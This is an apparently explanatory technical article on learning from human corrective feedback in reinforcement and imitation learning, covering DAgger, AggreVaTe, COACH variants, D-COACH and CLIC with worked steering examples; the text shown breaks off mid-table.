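# Learning from human corrective actions in deep reinforcement learning: from DAgger, COACH and Deep TAMER to methods that ask for fewer labels

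## What a corrective action label is and why learners need them

Software agents and robots can learn from human corrective actions. A person watches the system act while it is still learning and, when it goes wrong, tells it what it should have done. Most of this work is called interactive imitation learning, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines as learning from a teacher inside the training loop of a system that makes decisions in sequence. Driving and moving a robot arm both require such decisions, because each action changes the situation in which the system must choose the next one.

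Learning from corrective actions borrows from reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour by trial and error, and from standard imitation learning, which copies recorded demonstrations. "Deep" versions of either use neural networks, which can work from raw images but need a great deal of experience when they learn only by trial and error. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep TAMER* that deep reinforcement learning methods needed tens of millions of video frames to learn good strategies for Atari games. A person who already understands the task can spare the system much of this trial and error.

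Most of what follows uses one driving example. A car is on a gentle left-hand bend and has drifted towards the right edge of its lane. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and the system makes five steering decisions a second. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) used the same range and rate for a kart-racing game. The system is steering 0.4 to the right, but the person watching would steer 0.2 to the left.

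### States, actions and what they are worth

The learner is the system being trained. The teacher is whoever supplies the feedback, usually a person; a program that takes the person's place is called a simulated teacher. A state is the situation at one moment, which the learner receives here as a camera image. An action is what the learner does in that state, here a steering value. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep methods, it is a neural network that takes in the image and outputs the steering value.

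Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that the learner receives after each action. For example, a car might earn one point for every second it stays on the road. The learner should take into account later points as well as the next one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions for this. The Q-function is the total reward to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. (The usual definition also discounts distant rewards, which this example ignores.) If steering right leads to 5 more points on average and steering left to 18, the Q-function's values for those actions are 5 and 18.

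Now suppose the policy is partly random, and in this state it steers right four times out of five and left the fifth time. The value of the state is the average of the two Q-values, weighted by those probabilities: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 18 = 7.6. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus that average, so it compares the action with what the learner usually does. Steering right has an advantage of −2.6 and steering left has an advantage of +10.4. If the learner came to steer left here every time, the value of the state would rise to 18 and the advantage of steering left would fall to zero, even though steering left would be as good as before.

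Many corrective methods don't receive any of these numbers. Somebody has to write the reward function, and computing it on a physical robot may require extra sensors. That is one reason *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) does without one. The vocabulary still matters, because some algorithms treat a person's "good" or "bad" as an estimate of a Q-value, and others as an estimate of an advantage.

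### Why good demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to use a teacher is behaviour cloning. The teacher drives while a recorder stores each state with the action the teacher took. Supervised learning then adjusts the policy so that its steering matches the recorded steering as closely as possible, for instance by minimising the average squared difference. The learner doesn't drive until training is over.

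A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so a network that learns from that driving is never shown how to get back from the edge. Pomerleau noted this problem in 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, which described a network that learned to steer a converted van from about five minutes of a person's driving. To supply the missing examples, Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate each camera image, making 14 more in which the van appeared to stand up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated what the driver would have had to do from there. These were corrective labels of a sort, computed from geometry. The method requires knowing how the camera sits relative to the ground and having a formula for the right response, and few tasks meet both conditions.

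Without such a fix, more demonstrations may not help. In the kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a cloned policy on more and more laps of a human expert's driving, at about 1,000 labelled images a lap, and it fell off the track as often as before. The extra laps were nearly all alike. The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game. The program always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of Mario standing right against one, and he often got stuck there.

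This is usually called covariate shift, because the states the learner meets when it acts differ from the states it trained on. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the teacher's line, where the policy is a little less reliable, so the next error is likely to be larger. Ross and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. The car in the example got into its position through this build-up of errors. It steers right, perhaps because the most similar image in its training data came from a right-hand bend.

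Larger and more flexible networks have not solved the problem. Diffusion policies, for example, generate actions by gradually removing noise and can represent several good ways of doing a task. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) note in *From Action Labels to Sets* that these policies remain vulnerable to the problem when they learn from demonstrations alone.

A corrective action label supplies the missing example by pairing a state the learner reached with the action the teacher says it should take there, such as a particular image with the action −0.2. The state comes from the learner's own driving, whereas in behaviour cloning both the state and the action come from the teacher.

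### What the teacher can give

The simplest feedback is the exact action, as in the label just described. It gives the learner a target and the size of its error, 0.6 to the right. The learner can't tell from it whether −0.1 or −0.3 would have done equally well, or how much harm +0.4 would have caused. Li and colleagues warn against taking such a label too literally, because a flexible network can fit the teacher's mistakes as closely as the teacher's correct actions.

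Exact actions are also hard for people to give. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that drivers steer partly by feeling how the car responds, and that they lose this feedback when the steering wheel is disconnected. Labelling a recording afterwards is no easier, especially for robot arms, according to *RoboCopilot* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by taking over control from them.

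A directional correction asks for less. The teacher presses "left", and the record holds the state, the learner's action of +0.4 and a sign, −1. To turn this into something a network can train on, the algorithm adds a fixed step *e* in the indicated direction:

target = learner's action + *e* × direction

With *e* = 0.1, the target is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is still a turn to the right. The teacher would need to press the button about six times, with the policy moving a full step each time, before the car steered as the teacher wants. The teacher only needs to know which way is better, but the label doesn't include the size of the correction. Old labels can also become wrong as the policy changes. Once the learner has reached −0.2, a stored target of +0.3 for the same state pulls it back towards the edge. Direction labels only make sense when actions lie on a scale, so they can't be used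 for a choice between opening a door and ringing the bell.

With evaluative feedback, the teacher only judges the action, so the record holds the state, the action +0.4 and a number that means "bad". The learner can infer that it should do this less often, but not whether to steer gently left, hard left or straight ahead. The feedback also leaves some doubt about which action the teacher meant, because people take time to react. Deep TAMER, which learns from such judgements, lets each one apply to any action taken between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, which is about 19 steering actions at five decisions a second. It is also unclear what "bad" means, because the teacher may be judging the action against a fixed standard or against how the learner has been driving lately.

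The teacher can also take the wheel. A three-second takeover yields fifteen state-action pairs, in which the steering might start at −0.3, move to −0.2, and then ease towards zero as the car settles in its lane. These pairs show the learner a whole recovery, and the teacher can see how the car responds while steering. But if the teacher reacts half a second late, the first recorded state comes after the learner's bad decision, and the image on which the learner based that decision never receives a label. Stretches without a takeover are also ambiguous, because the learner may have driven well or the teacher may have been looking at something else.

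The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) mainly divides these four into feedback on how well the learner is doing, which covers the judgement, and feedback on how to improve, which covers the other three. Celemin and colleagues add that signals containing more information take more skill to give. For example, someone who can't drive can still recognise that a car is heading for a ditch.

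### Two algorithms called COACH

Two unrelated algorithms are called COACH. Corrective-advice COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans) learns from directions, so in the example its teacher presses "left". Actor-critic COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017). Its teacher presses "bad", and the algorithm uses the numerical value of that feedback where a reinforcement learning method would use the advantage.

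The deep versions are also easy to confuse. D-COACH extends corrective-advice COACH and Deep COACH extends actor-critic COACH, yet the abstract of the D-COACH paper gives the method's full name as "Deep COACH". To avoid confusion, Celemin and colleagues write COACHc for corrective COACH and COACHe for evaluative COACH.

Strictly speaking, neither Deep TAMER nor actor-critic COACH learns from corrective action labels. They still belong to the same line of research because, in both, a person responds during training to states the learner has reached by its own actions. Behaviour cloning lacks this feedback. Deep TAMER and D-COACH also both compress camera images with a pretrained network and keep old feedback in a buffer to train on again. Judging methods are also worth covering because they require the least of a teacher, who only has to judge the learner's behaviour.

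### Where the methods differ, and what they cost

The methods differ in what the human gives, who decides when they give it, and how the signal enters training. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed as a remedy for drift, the teacher labels every state the learner visits. Later methods have a gate, a rule for when the human takes control or is asked a question. A method is human-gated if the person decides, which requires them to keep watching, and learner-gated if the system decides, which requires it to detect when it needs help. In training, an exact action can be a target for supervised learning, as in behaviour cloning but with different states. A judgement can be a score for the network to predict or a weight on the next policy update. Data from a takeover can also be stored in the memory of a reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside the learner's own experience.

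These choices make it hard to compare what methods require, because papers count different things. Some count labelled states. Kelly and colleagues, for example, started from 10,000 and added up to 2,000 in each round of training. Others count requests to the human, or takeovers. Warnell and colleagues report the time spent on human feedback, which was 15 minutes for the Atari game of bowling. Environment steps, the actions carried out in the simulator or the world, are easier to collect in a simulator than on a robot, which can break things. A label budget caps labelled states or requests, but is a poor guide to the other quantities.

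*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the burden on the human teacher as *B* = *L* × *C* + *D*, where *C* is the number of switches of control in either direction, *L* is the time one switch takes and *D* is the number of actions the teacher performs. The unit of time is one action. Suppose the example car drives for ten minutes, or 3,000 environment steps, and a teacher who is busy with other work needs five seconds for each switch, during which the car can safely wait. At five steps per second, *L* = 25. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is typical.

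| Arrangement | Takeovers | Labelled states | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher watches throughout, takes over for 3 seconds at a time | 6 | 90 | 600 seconds |
| Learner asks for help, 1 second at a time | 20 | 100 | 220 seconds |
| Learner asks for help, 8 seconds at a time | 5 | 200 | 90 seconds |

The teacher who watches throughout gives the fewest labels but spends by far the most time. The arrangement with the most labels takes the least time because it interrupts the teacher only five times. Counting labelled states would therefore rank the three arrangements in the opposite order from counting minutes. The formula includes time for switching and steering but not for watching, so it would give only 18 seconds for the teacher in the first row, who has no other work to leave.

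None of the columns shows how well the car drives afterwards, or what happened to it in the meantime. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, caution that fewer interventions may reduce the human's work but leave the robot without help it needs to stay safe or finish its task. The trade-off between labels and interruptions also appears in experiments. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, Hoque and colleagues found that their method switched control less often than SafeDAgger, the learner-gated method it builds on, but used more teacher actions.

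## DAgger: labelling the states the learner reaches

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is a training procedure built around corrective action labels. Ross and colleagues published it in 2011, and many later methods change one or more of its steps.

### The algorithm

The dataset starts empty. Each round then has five steps:

1. Mix the teacher and the current learner into one driver. At every time step, the teacher's action goes to the controls with probability β and the learner's action with probability 1 − β.
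2. Let this mixed driver attempt the task, once or several times, for *T* steps each time.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in every state along the way, and store each state with that action.
4. Add these new pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new learner on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the learners from all the rounds take a validation test, and the best one is the result.

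The teacher labels each state regardless of who was in control. Suppose β is zero and the learner steers the car 0.4 to the right on the bend. The teacher's label of −0.2 goes into the dataset but doesn't affect the steering, so the car moves closer to the edge. A fifth of a second later the teacher labels that worse position too, perhaps with −0.3. A run that goes badly therefore produces labels for positions a good driver would never reach.

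The value of β usually starts at 1, so the teacher chooses every action in round one and the first trained learner is a behaviour-cloning policy. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink by a constant factor each round. If β = 0.5^(i−1) in round *i*, the teacher supplies half the actions in round two, a quarter in round three and about 6% in round five. The teacher stays involved because early learners have seen little data and wander into states that a better learner won't visit. The theory only requires that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero. A high β doesn't reduce the teacher's labelling, because β only determines whose action is executed.

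### Two bounds on the extra cost

The theory uses costs where the previous section used rewards, so lower is better. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the teacher's.

For behaviour cloning, ε is the learner's error rate in the states the teacher visits. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, even as errors build up, the learner's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most *T*²ε. If a task has *T* = 100 steps and the learner errs once in 200 decisions, then ε = 0.005, and the chance that the learner departs from the teacher's path at least once is at most 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where nothing limits its errors, and it could incur the maximum cost of 1 at every step, or 100 in total. Multiplying 100 by the 0.5 chance of departing gives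 50, which equals *T*²ε.

Now suppose instead that the learner errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself. Let the recovery cost *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. (In the previous section's terms, *u* is the largest advantage any action can have under the teacher's policy, with costs in place of rewards.) The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε. If *u* = 3, the bound is 3 × 100 × 0.005 = 1.5, compared with 50 for behaviour cloning.

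The proof replaces the learner with the teacher one step at a time. Start with a run in which the learner takes all 100 steps. Compare it with a run in which the learner takes the first 99 and the teacher takes the last one, then with a run in which the learner takes 98 and the teacher two, and so on until the teacher takes every step. The difference between the learner's cost and the teacher's is the sum of these 100 small differences:

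J(learner) − J(teacher) = Σ [J(learner for *t* steps, then teacher) − J(learner for *t* − 1 steps, then teacher)]

Here J is the expected total cost and the sum runs from *t* = 1 to *T*. The two runs inside a bracket have the same driver before step *t* and the same driver after it, so they can differ only because of the action at step *t*. The bracket is zero if the learner and the teacher would choose the same action there, and at most *u* otherwise. The learner disagrees with probability ε, averaged over the steps, so the average swap adds at most 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 to the expected total cost, and a hundred swaps add at most 1.5.

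DAgger's advantage depends on *u*, which is small when the teacher can get back to normal within a few steps, as a driver can after a fifth of a second of bad steering on an ordinary road. Beside a cliff, one bad action may ruin all the remaining steps, so *u* is close to *T* and both formulas give about 50. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases. This favours DAgger, because the learner's own states include awkward ones where the right action may be harder to learn. Later theoretical work has sharpened both bounds.

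### No-regret learning and its assumptions

The *uT*ε bound applies to any policy that rarely errs in the states it reaches, but it does not show how to find one. Finding one is difficult because retraining changes the policy, which changes the states in which it has to do well.

Ross and colleagues got round this with a result from online learning, where a learner faces a series of rounds and commits to a policy in each one before finding out its loss. The learner's regret is its average loss over the rounds minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm has regret that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

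In DAgger, the loss for a round is the disagreement with the teacher in the states that round's driver reached. Suppose β is zero and three successive learners disagree with the teacher in 30, 10 and 5 per cent of their own states, an average of 15 per cent. If the best fixed policy would have disagreed in 4 per cent of all those states together, the regret is 11 percentage points. With enough rounds, the learners' average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. At least one learner must be no worse than the average, and that learner has a small error *in its own states*, as the *uT*ε bound requires. DAgger retrains on everything collected so far, which is a no-regret algorithm called "follow the leader", provided the loss has the right shape.

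Even with unlimited data in every round, the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, which is 300 in the example before constants and logarithms. With only a few runs per round, the general result requires on the order of *u*²*T*² rounds, or 90,000. The 2011 experiments used 20 rounds, so although the theory explains why the method can work, it can't be used to estimate how many labels a real task will take.

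The loss also has to be strongly convex, meaning that its graph against the policy's parameters is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere and has one lowest point. A linear controller trained on squared error, with a penalty on large weights, meets this condition. A deep network generally doesn't, and neither does a loss that counts wrong actions. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that with a counting loss, there are tasks in which no method can guarantee vanishing regret if it always picks a policy from the original class. They therefore allow random mixtures of policies. Training on a convex substitute for the count is more common, but it can produce a very different policy from the one that minimises the count when no policy in the class matches the teacher exactly.

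The last assumption is that a single policy fits the teacher well across all the states collected. This holds if the class of policies contains the teacher's policy. Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022) prove in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* that DAgger's total regret then stays below a constant however long training lasts.

*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A task has two steps, and a policy is a single number *x* that serves as the action in both. The first action moves the system to position 10*x*. Only the second step has a cost, the squared distance between the action and the position, so the teacher's label there is always the position. The best policy is *x* = 0, which has zero cost. If training starts from *x* = 1, the system lands at 10, the label is 10,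 and retraining gives *x* = 10. The system then lands at 100, and the best fit to the labels 10 and 100 is their average, 55. The next round gives 220. The learner gets worse every round because its labels come from states further and further out, and no single number fits them all. If the multiplier were below 1, the same procedure would settle at zero.

DAgger returns the best learner in the sequence, not the last, because its guarantee covers only the best one. Identifying it takes extra test runs.

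### The experiments

In the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert trained a linear controller that steered using a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and Ross and colleagues counted falls per lap. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels, and the expert drove only in the first round. The learner almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Extra laps of demonstrations had made no difference, so the improvement came from labelling the states the learner reached rather than from adding more labels.

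With an earlier method called SMILe, which chooses at random among policies from different rounds, the learner still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. At five labels a second, DAgger's 15 laps amount to about 50 minutes of labelling. A person could manage that, but the experiment used a single track and a very simple learner.

In Super Mario Bros., the planning program was the teacher, and the learner chose which of four buttons to press. The score was the average distance Mario covered in a stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. With β = 0.5^(i−1) the score reached 3,030, less than 2 per cent above the 2,980 reached when the teacher stopped acting after round one. The score was probably higher because Mario often got stuck, which filled the early datasets with near-copies of one situation, and an occasional action from the teacher freed him to reach new ones. When the teacher acted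 more often, with β = 0.9^(i−1), learning was much slower and the score was still rising when the 20 rounds ended.

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the learner read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. The correct transcription served as the teacher. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82 per cent of characters right. Training with the previous letter always correct raised this to 83.6 per cent, and DAgger, which trains on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5 per cent. The gain is modest, perhaps because one wrong letter affects the next input much less than one wrong turn does on a race track.

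A year later, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used a human pilot's labels to teach a small drone to dodge trees with one cheap camera. After three rounds of training, it flew about 40 metres between failures in dense forest, where the pilot managed about 80. In a sparser park it averaged about 50 metres, while the pilot flew more than 220 without hitting a tree. Many of the failures happened because the camera's view was too narrow to show a tree at the drone's side. In the dense forest the drone did slightly worse after the second round than after the first, then much better after the third, so the ups and downs that Cheng and Boots describe also occur outside toy problems. The flights show that DAgger can work on a real robot with a human labeller, but not how much of the improvement came from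 labelling the drone's own states, because the first-round controller, in effect a cloned policy, also had less data than the later ones.

### Counting the cost of an action: AggreVaTe

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, imagine a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. A learner that takes the muddy road gets one label correcting that choice, then many on how to drive on mud. It can agree with the teacher almost everywhere and still lose the race because it takes the wrong road.

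Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, proposed a variant for such cases called AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and then tries an action. The teacher takes over and finishes the task, and the dataset records the total cost from that moment on. Training then favours actions that led to low costs, whether or not the teacher would have chosen them. If even the teacher can't avoid the cliff after an action, the recorded cost is very high and the learner learns to avoid that action. In principle, the learner can outperform the teacher by picking an action that leads to a lower cost than the teacher's own choice.

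A run of 100 steps gives DAgger 100 labels but AggreVaTe only one cost, which somebody has to be able to measure. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. They also describe a case where AggreVaTe fails. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. A skilled teacher can take the short road at low cost, so its recorded cost is lower, but a learner that can't steer as precisely will fall off.

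### Labelling without holding the controls

A planning program needs only some computing time to label every state. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels per round, or 100,000 in total. A person giving five labels a second would have needed about five and a half hours to produce that many.

The person also has to choose actions that are not carried out. In the forest flights, Ross and colleagues found that the pilot could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but not how sharply. Without seeing the drone respond, the pilot tended to turn too far, and performance could degrade quickly if the learner copied this. Labels improved when the screen showed a line marking roughly where the current command would take the drone. The pilot's labels also lagged, because the pilot could only respond to a swerve after it had begun. Labelling a recording played at a third of its real speed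 solved this, but a minute of flight then took three minutes to label. Because DAgger needs labels from wherever the learner goes, even when it is about to hit a tree, the pilot had to be free to take over or force a landing. With these interventions, DAgger's guarantee holds only if the learner can learn a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe.

Laskey and colleagues measured the effect of labelling without controlling the robot. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained the robot further with 40 more demonstrations and, separately, with DAgger. For DAgger, the students used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own attempts on half-speed video. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained with DAgger about 40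 per cent.

Five of the students later drove the robot and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between their labels and their original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. During its own attempts, the robot had also reached positions that required backing up or sudden changes of direction, which are harder to learn. Two rounds of labelling is a short trial for DAgger, but it showed that people's labels can differ a good deal from the commands they give when driving.

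DAgger's advantage may also depend on how flexible the learner is. In simulated grid worlds with a perfect teacher, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model, but the two did equally well when it was a decision tree flexible enough to represent the teacher's policy.

Raising β lets the person's actions through some of the time, but control then switches at random between the person and the learner. Kelly and colleagues point out that this feels to a driver like a lag in the steering, and that people change how they drive in response. In their simulated driving task, DAgger's learner became erratic in the later rounds, as β fell and the person had less control. They suspect that the labels had deteriorated. Their own method, HG-DAgger, records labels only while the person has uninterrupted control.

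## Corrections that give a direction: corrective-advice COACH, D-COACH and CLIC

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar introduced corrective-advice COACH in 2015. It suits teachers like the forest pilot, who knew which way the drone should turn but not how sharply.

### A fixed step and a model of past advice

Each dimension of the action has its own signal *h*, which is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no advice. The label is the learner's action plus *h* × *e*, where *e* is a step size the designer sets in advance.

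The car in the running example steers 0.4 to the right and the teacher presses "left", so *h* = −1. With *e* = 0.5, the label is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The teacher wants −0.2, but pressing "left" again gives −0.6, and then pressing "right" leads back to −0.1. If the policy moved all the way to its label each time, it would alternate between −0.1 and −0.6 forever.

COACH avoids this with a second model, *H*, which predicts the advice the teacher tends to give in a state. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the update as follows, simplified here to a single state:

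new *H* = *H* + β(*h* − *H*)

step = (|*H*| + *c*) × *e*

Here β is a learning rate and *c* is a small constant that stops the step from shrinking to nothing. If the teacher keeps pressing "left", *H* approaches −1 and the steps stay large. If the advice alternates, *H* stays near zero and the steps get smaller. With *e* = 0.5, β = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *H* starting at zero, three presses bring the car almost exactly to −0.2:

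| Advice | *H* after the press | Step | Steering after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Left | −0.75 | 0.425 | −0.325 |
| Right | 0.125 | 0.1125 | −0.2125 |

In the full algorithm, the policy and *H* are both weighted sums of features that each respond to one region of the state space, so advice in one state also changes the steering in similar states. But someone has to design the features, which gets difficult as the number of dimensions grows. Wout and colleagues couldn't find features that let COACH learn a simulated moon landing.

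Wout and colleagues' version of COACH uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It makes large adjustments where it has had little advice and small ones where the advice has conflicted. Four human teachers used it successfully on the moon-landing task, but on two easier tasks its advantage over COACH was not statistically significant. The method can also request advice when its predictions are uncertain. This sped up learning with a simulated teacher, but Wout and colleagues didn't test it with people.

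### D-COACH: a neural network and a memory

D-COACH, which Pérez-Dattari and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the hand-designed features with a neural network. A person can't give enough corrections to train a network both to process camera images and to choose actions, so D-COACH first trains an autoencoder on images recorded from the task. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. D-COACH keeps the compressing half, called the encoder, and freezes it. The teacher's corrections train only the layers after the encoder.

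D-COACH also drops *H* and keeps a replay buffer of past corrections instead. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Observe the state and carry out the policy's action.
2. If the teacher gives advice, compute the label as in COACH and adjust the network slightly towards it.
3. Train on a random batch of old corrections from the buffer, then add the new one. If the buffer is full, delete the oldest.
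4. Every ten time steps, train on another random batch, even if the teacher has given no new advice.

The experiments used *e* = 1, so pressing "left" when the action is 0.4 produces the label −0.6. A single update moves the network's output only part of the way to that label, by an amount that depends on both the learning rate and *e*. Replay then trains the network on the same label many more times.

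### Experiments with ten people and a simulated teacher

Ten people taught D-COACH to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart-Pole) and to drive in Car Racing, a game seen from above in which the learner controls steering, acceleration and braking. Each had about five minutes to practise teaching. In Car Racing, a single key changed several controls at once. For example, "left" also reduced acceleration. Teachers did better with this arrangement.

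For the more controlled comparisons, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a simulated teacher, a good policy that a person had previously trained with D-COACH. Its advice in each dimension was the sign of the difference between its own action and the learner's. It gave advice with probability 0.6 × exp(−τ × time step), so advice became less frequent as training went on. In Car Racing, which ran at 20.5 steps a second, this meant about 12 pieces of advice a second at the start and half as many after 38 minutes. The experimenters could also make the teacher give wrong advice at a chosen rate.

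With this teacher, the buffer mattered more than the quality of the advice. D-COACH learned more from advice that was wrong 20 per cent of the time than a version without the buffer learned from perfect advice. The teacher's key presses are the only source of new information, and without a buffer the algorithm uses each one only once. Replaying them many times probably also lets the correct advice outweigh the mistakes.

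Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also compared D-COACH with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They measured time as it would pass on a physical robot, without speeding up the simulator. D-COACH performed far better throughout on both tasks, with both human and simulated teachers. This shows that advice can produce a working policy in the minutes a person might be willing to spend with a robot, while trial and error produces very little in that time. But D-COACH had help from someone who already knew how to drive, whereas DDPG had to learn from a reward alone. DDPG can also run much faster than real time in a simulator and takes none of a teacher's time. The comparison also doesn't show whether directions were the best use of the teachers' time, because nobody gave demonstrations or exact labels for the same number of minutes.

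One experienced teacher trained a Car Racing policy for about 75 minutes. Its average score was 903 ± 46 over 20 evaluations, each on 100 random tracks. The game counts as solved at 900, and the policy's average ranged from 895 to 909 between evaluations, so a single evaluation could have put it on either side of the threshold. The best reinforcement learning result in the comparison, from World Models, was 906 ± 21. The policy's score is little evidence of what a beginner could achieve, because the only teacher was experienced.

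A person also taught a real Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive around a track and then to stay in the right-hand lane. This showed that the method works outside a simulator, but the experiment did not compare it with another method.

Recording images for the encoder takes up the teacher's time before teaching starts. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) removed that stage by training the autoencoder during teaching, on the images stored with the corrections. When the reconstructions are good enough, the algorithm freezes the encoder so that further corrections don't spoil it. In 20-minute sessions with ten people, this cut the teaching time by about 45 per cent in Car Racing and by more than 80 per cent in a simulated Duckiebot task. An experienced teacher trained a real Duckiebot from scratch in six minutes.

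### The trouble with an invented label

COACH computes its labels, so a label may be an action the teacher doesn't want, whereas in DAgger the teacher chooses the action used as the label. Suppose the right steering is 0.3 and the car steers 0.4. The teacher correctly presses "left", and with *e* = 0.5 the label is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. This label is off by 0.4, while the original action was off by only 0.1.

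A smaller step reduces the overshoot, but old labels still go out of date as the policy improves. D-COACH reduces this problem by keeping only recent corrections, 200 of them in Cart-Pole and 1,000 in Car Racing. Li and colleagues object that this makes the network overfit to the latest attempts and wastes earlier advice. The Gaussian-process version discards old examples more selectively, deleting the most similar one when new advice arrives in a familiar state.

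Another remedy is to train a network to predict which direction the teacher would give for any state and action. BD-COACH, from a 2021 master's thesis by Lopez Bosque, does this, and when it replays an old state, it computes a new label from the policy's current action.

*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar network to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. The network adjusts a proposed action repeatedly until the changes become small, and the learner then tries the result. With programs as teachers, the method needed about a fifth as many labels as learning from good-or-bad judgements in a billiards game, and almost a tenth as many in a navigation task. However, the navigation task took 350 to 500 directions, compared with only 50 to 100 actions when learning from demonstrations. Directions would save the teacher time there only if each one were several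 times quicker to give than an exact action.

### CLIC: a set of acceptable actions

In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li and colleagues propose CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections). CLIC uses the made-up point to draw a boundary between actions that fit the correction and actions that don't, instead of treating the point as a target.

With *e* = 0.2, if the learner tries 0.4 and the teacher presses "left", the correction gives the point 0.2. The acceptable set contains every action closer to 0.2 than to 0.4, so everything below 0.3. If the learner next tries 0 and the teacher presses "left" again, the new set is everything below −0.1. The learner then tries −0.5, the teacher presses "right", and the set is everything above −0.4. Only actions between −0.4 and −0.1 satisfy all three corrections. The teacher's −0.2 is one of them, so replaying the old corrections does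 no harm once the learner reaches it.

A boundary can still exclude the right action, as the first press would have done if the right action had been 0.35. CLIC has a setting that moves the boundary closer to the learner's action to make this less likely.

When an action has several dimensions, one boundary leaves too many actions acceptable. If the teacher tells a car to steer left, half of all combinations of steering and acceleration lie on the acceptable side, including a hard left at full speed. CLIC therefore adds 128 more boundaries, which together enclose a cone around the advised direction. Li and colleagues use a cone 30 degrees wide for accurate directions and 100 degrees wide for unreliable ones. If the advice is 45 degrees off, a cone narrower than 90 degrees can miss the right action, and in their tests with such advice, success fell once the cone was narrower than that.

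If the teacher gives an exact action, CLIC can instead treat every action within some radius of it as acceptable. Suppose the learner steers 0.4, the teacher steers −0.2, and the radius is half the distance between them. The acceptable actions run from −0.5 to 0.1. With a radius of zero, this becomes behaviour cloning.

### How CLIC trains on a set

The main version of CLIC uses an energy-based model, a network that gives every action in a state a number called its energy. The lower the energy, the more likely the policy is to choose the action. For each correction, the algorithm samples several hundred actions and works out a target probability for each:

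target probability ∝ membership × current probability

Membership is a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly across the boundary. Training then reduces the difference between the target probabilities and the policy's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table shows an example for the first press of "left", with only three sampled actions, invented starting probabilities and Li and colleagues' smoothing.

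| Action | Current probability | Membership | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

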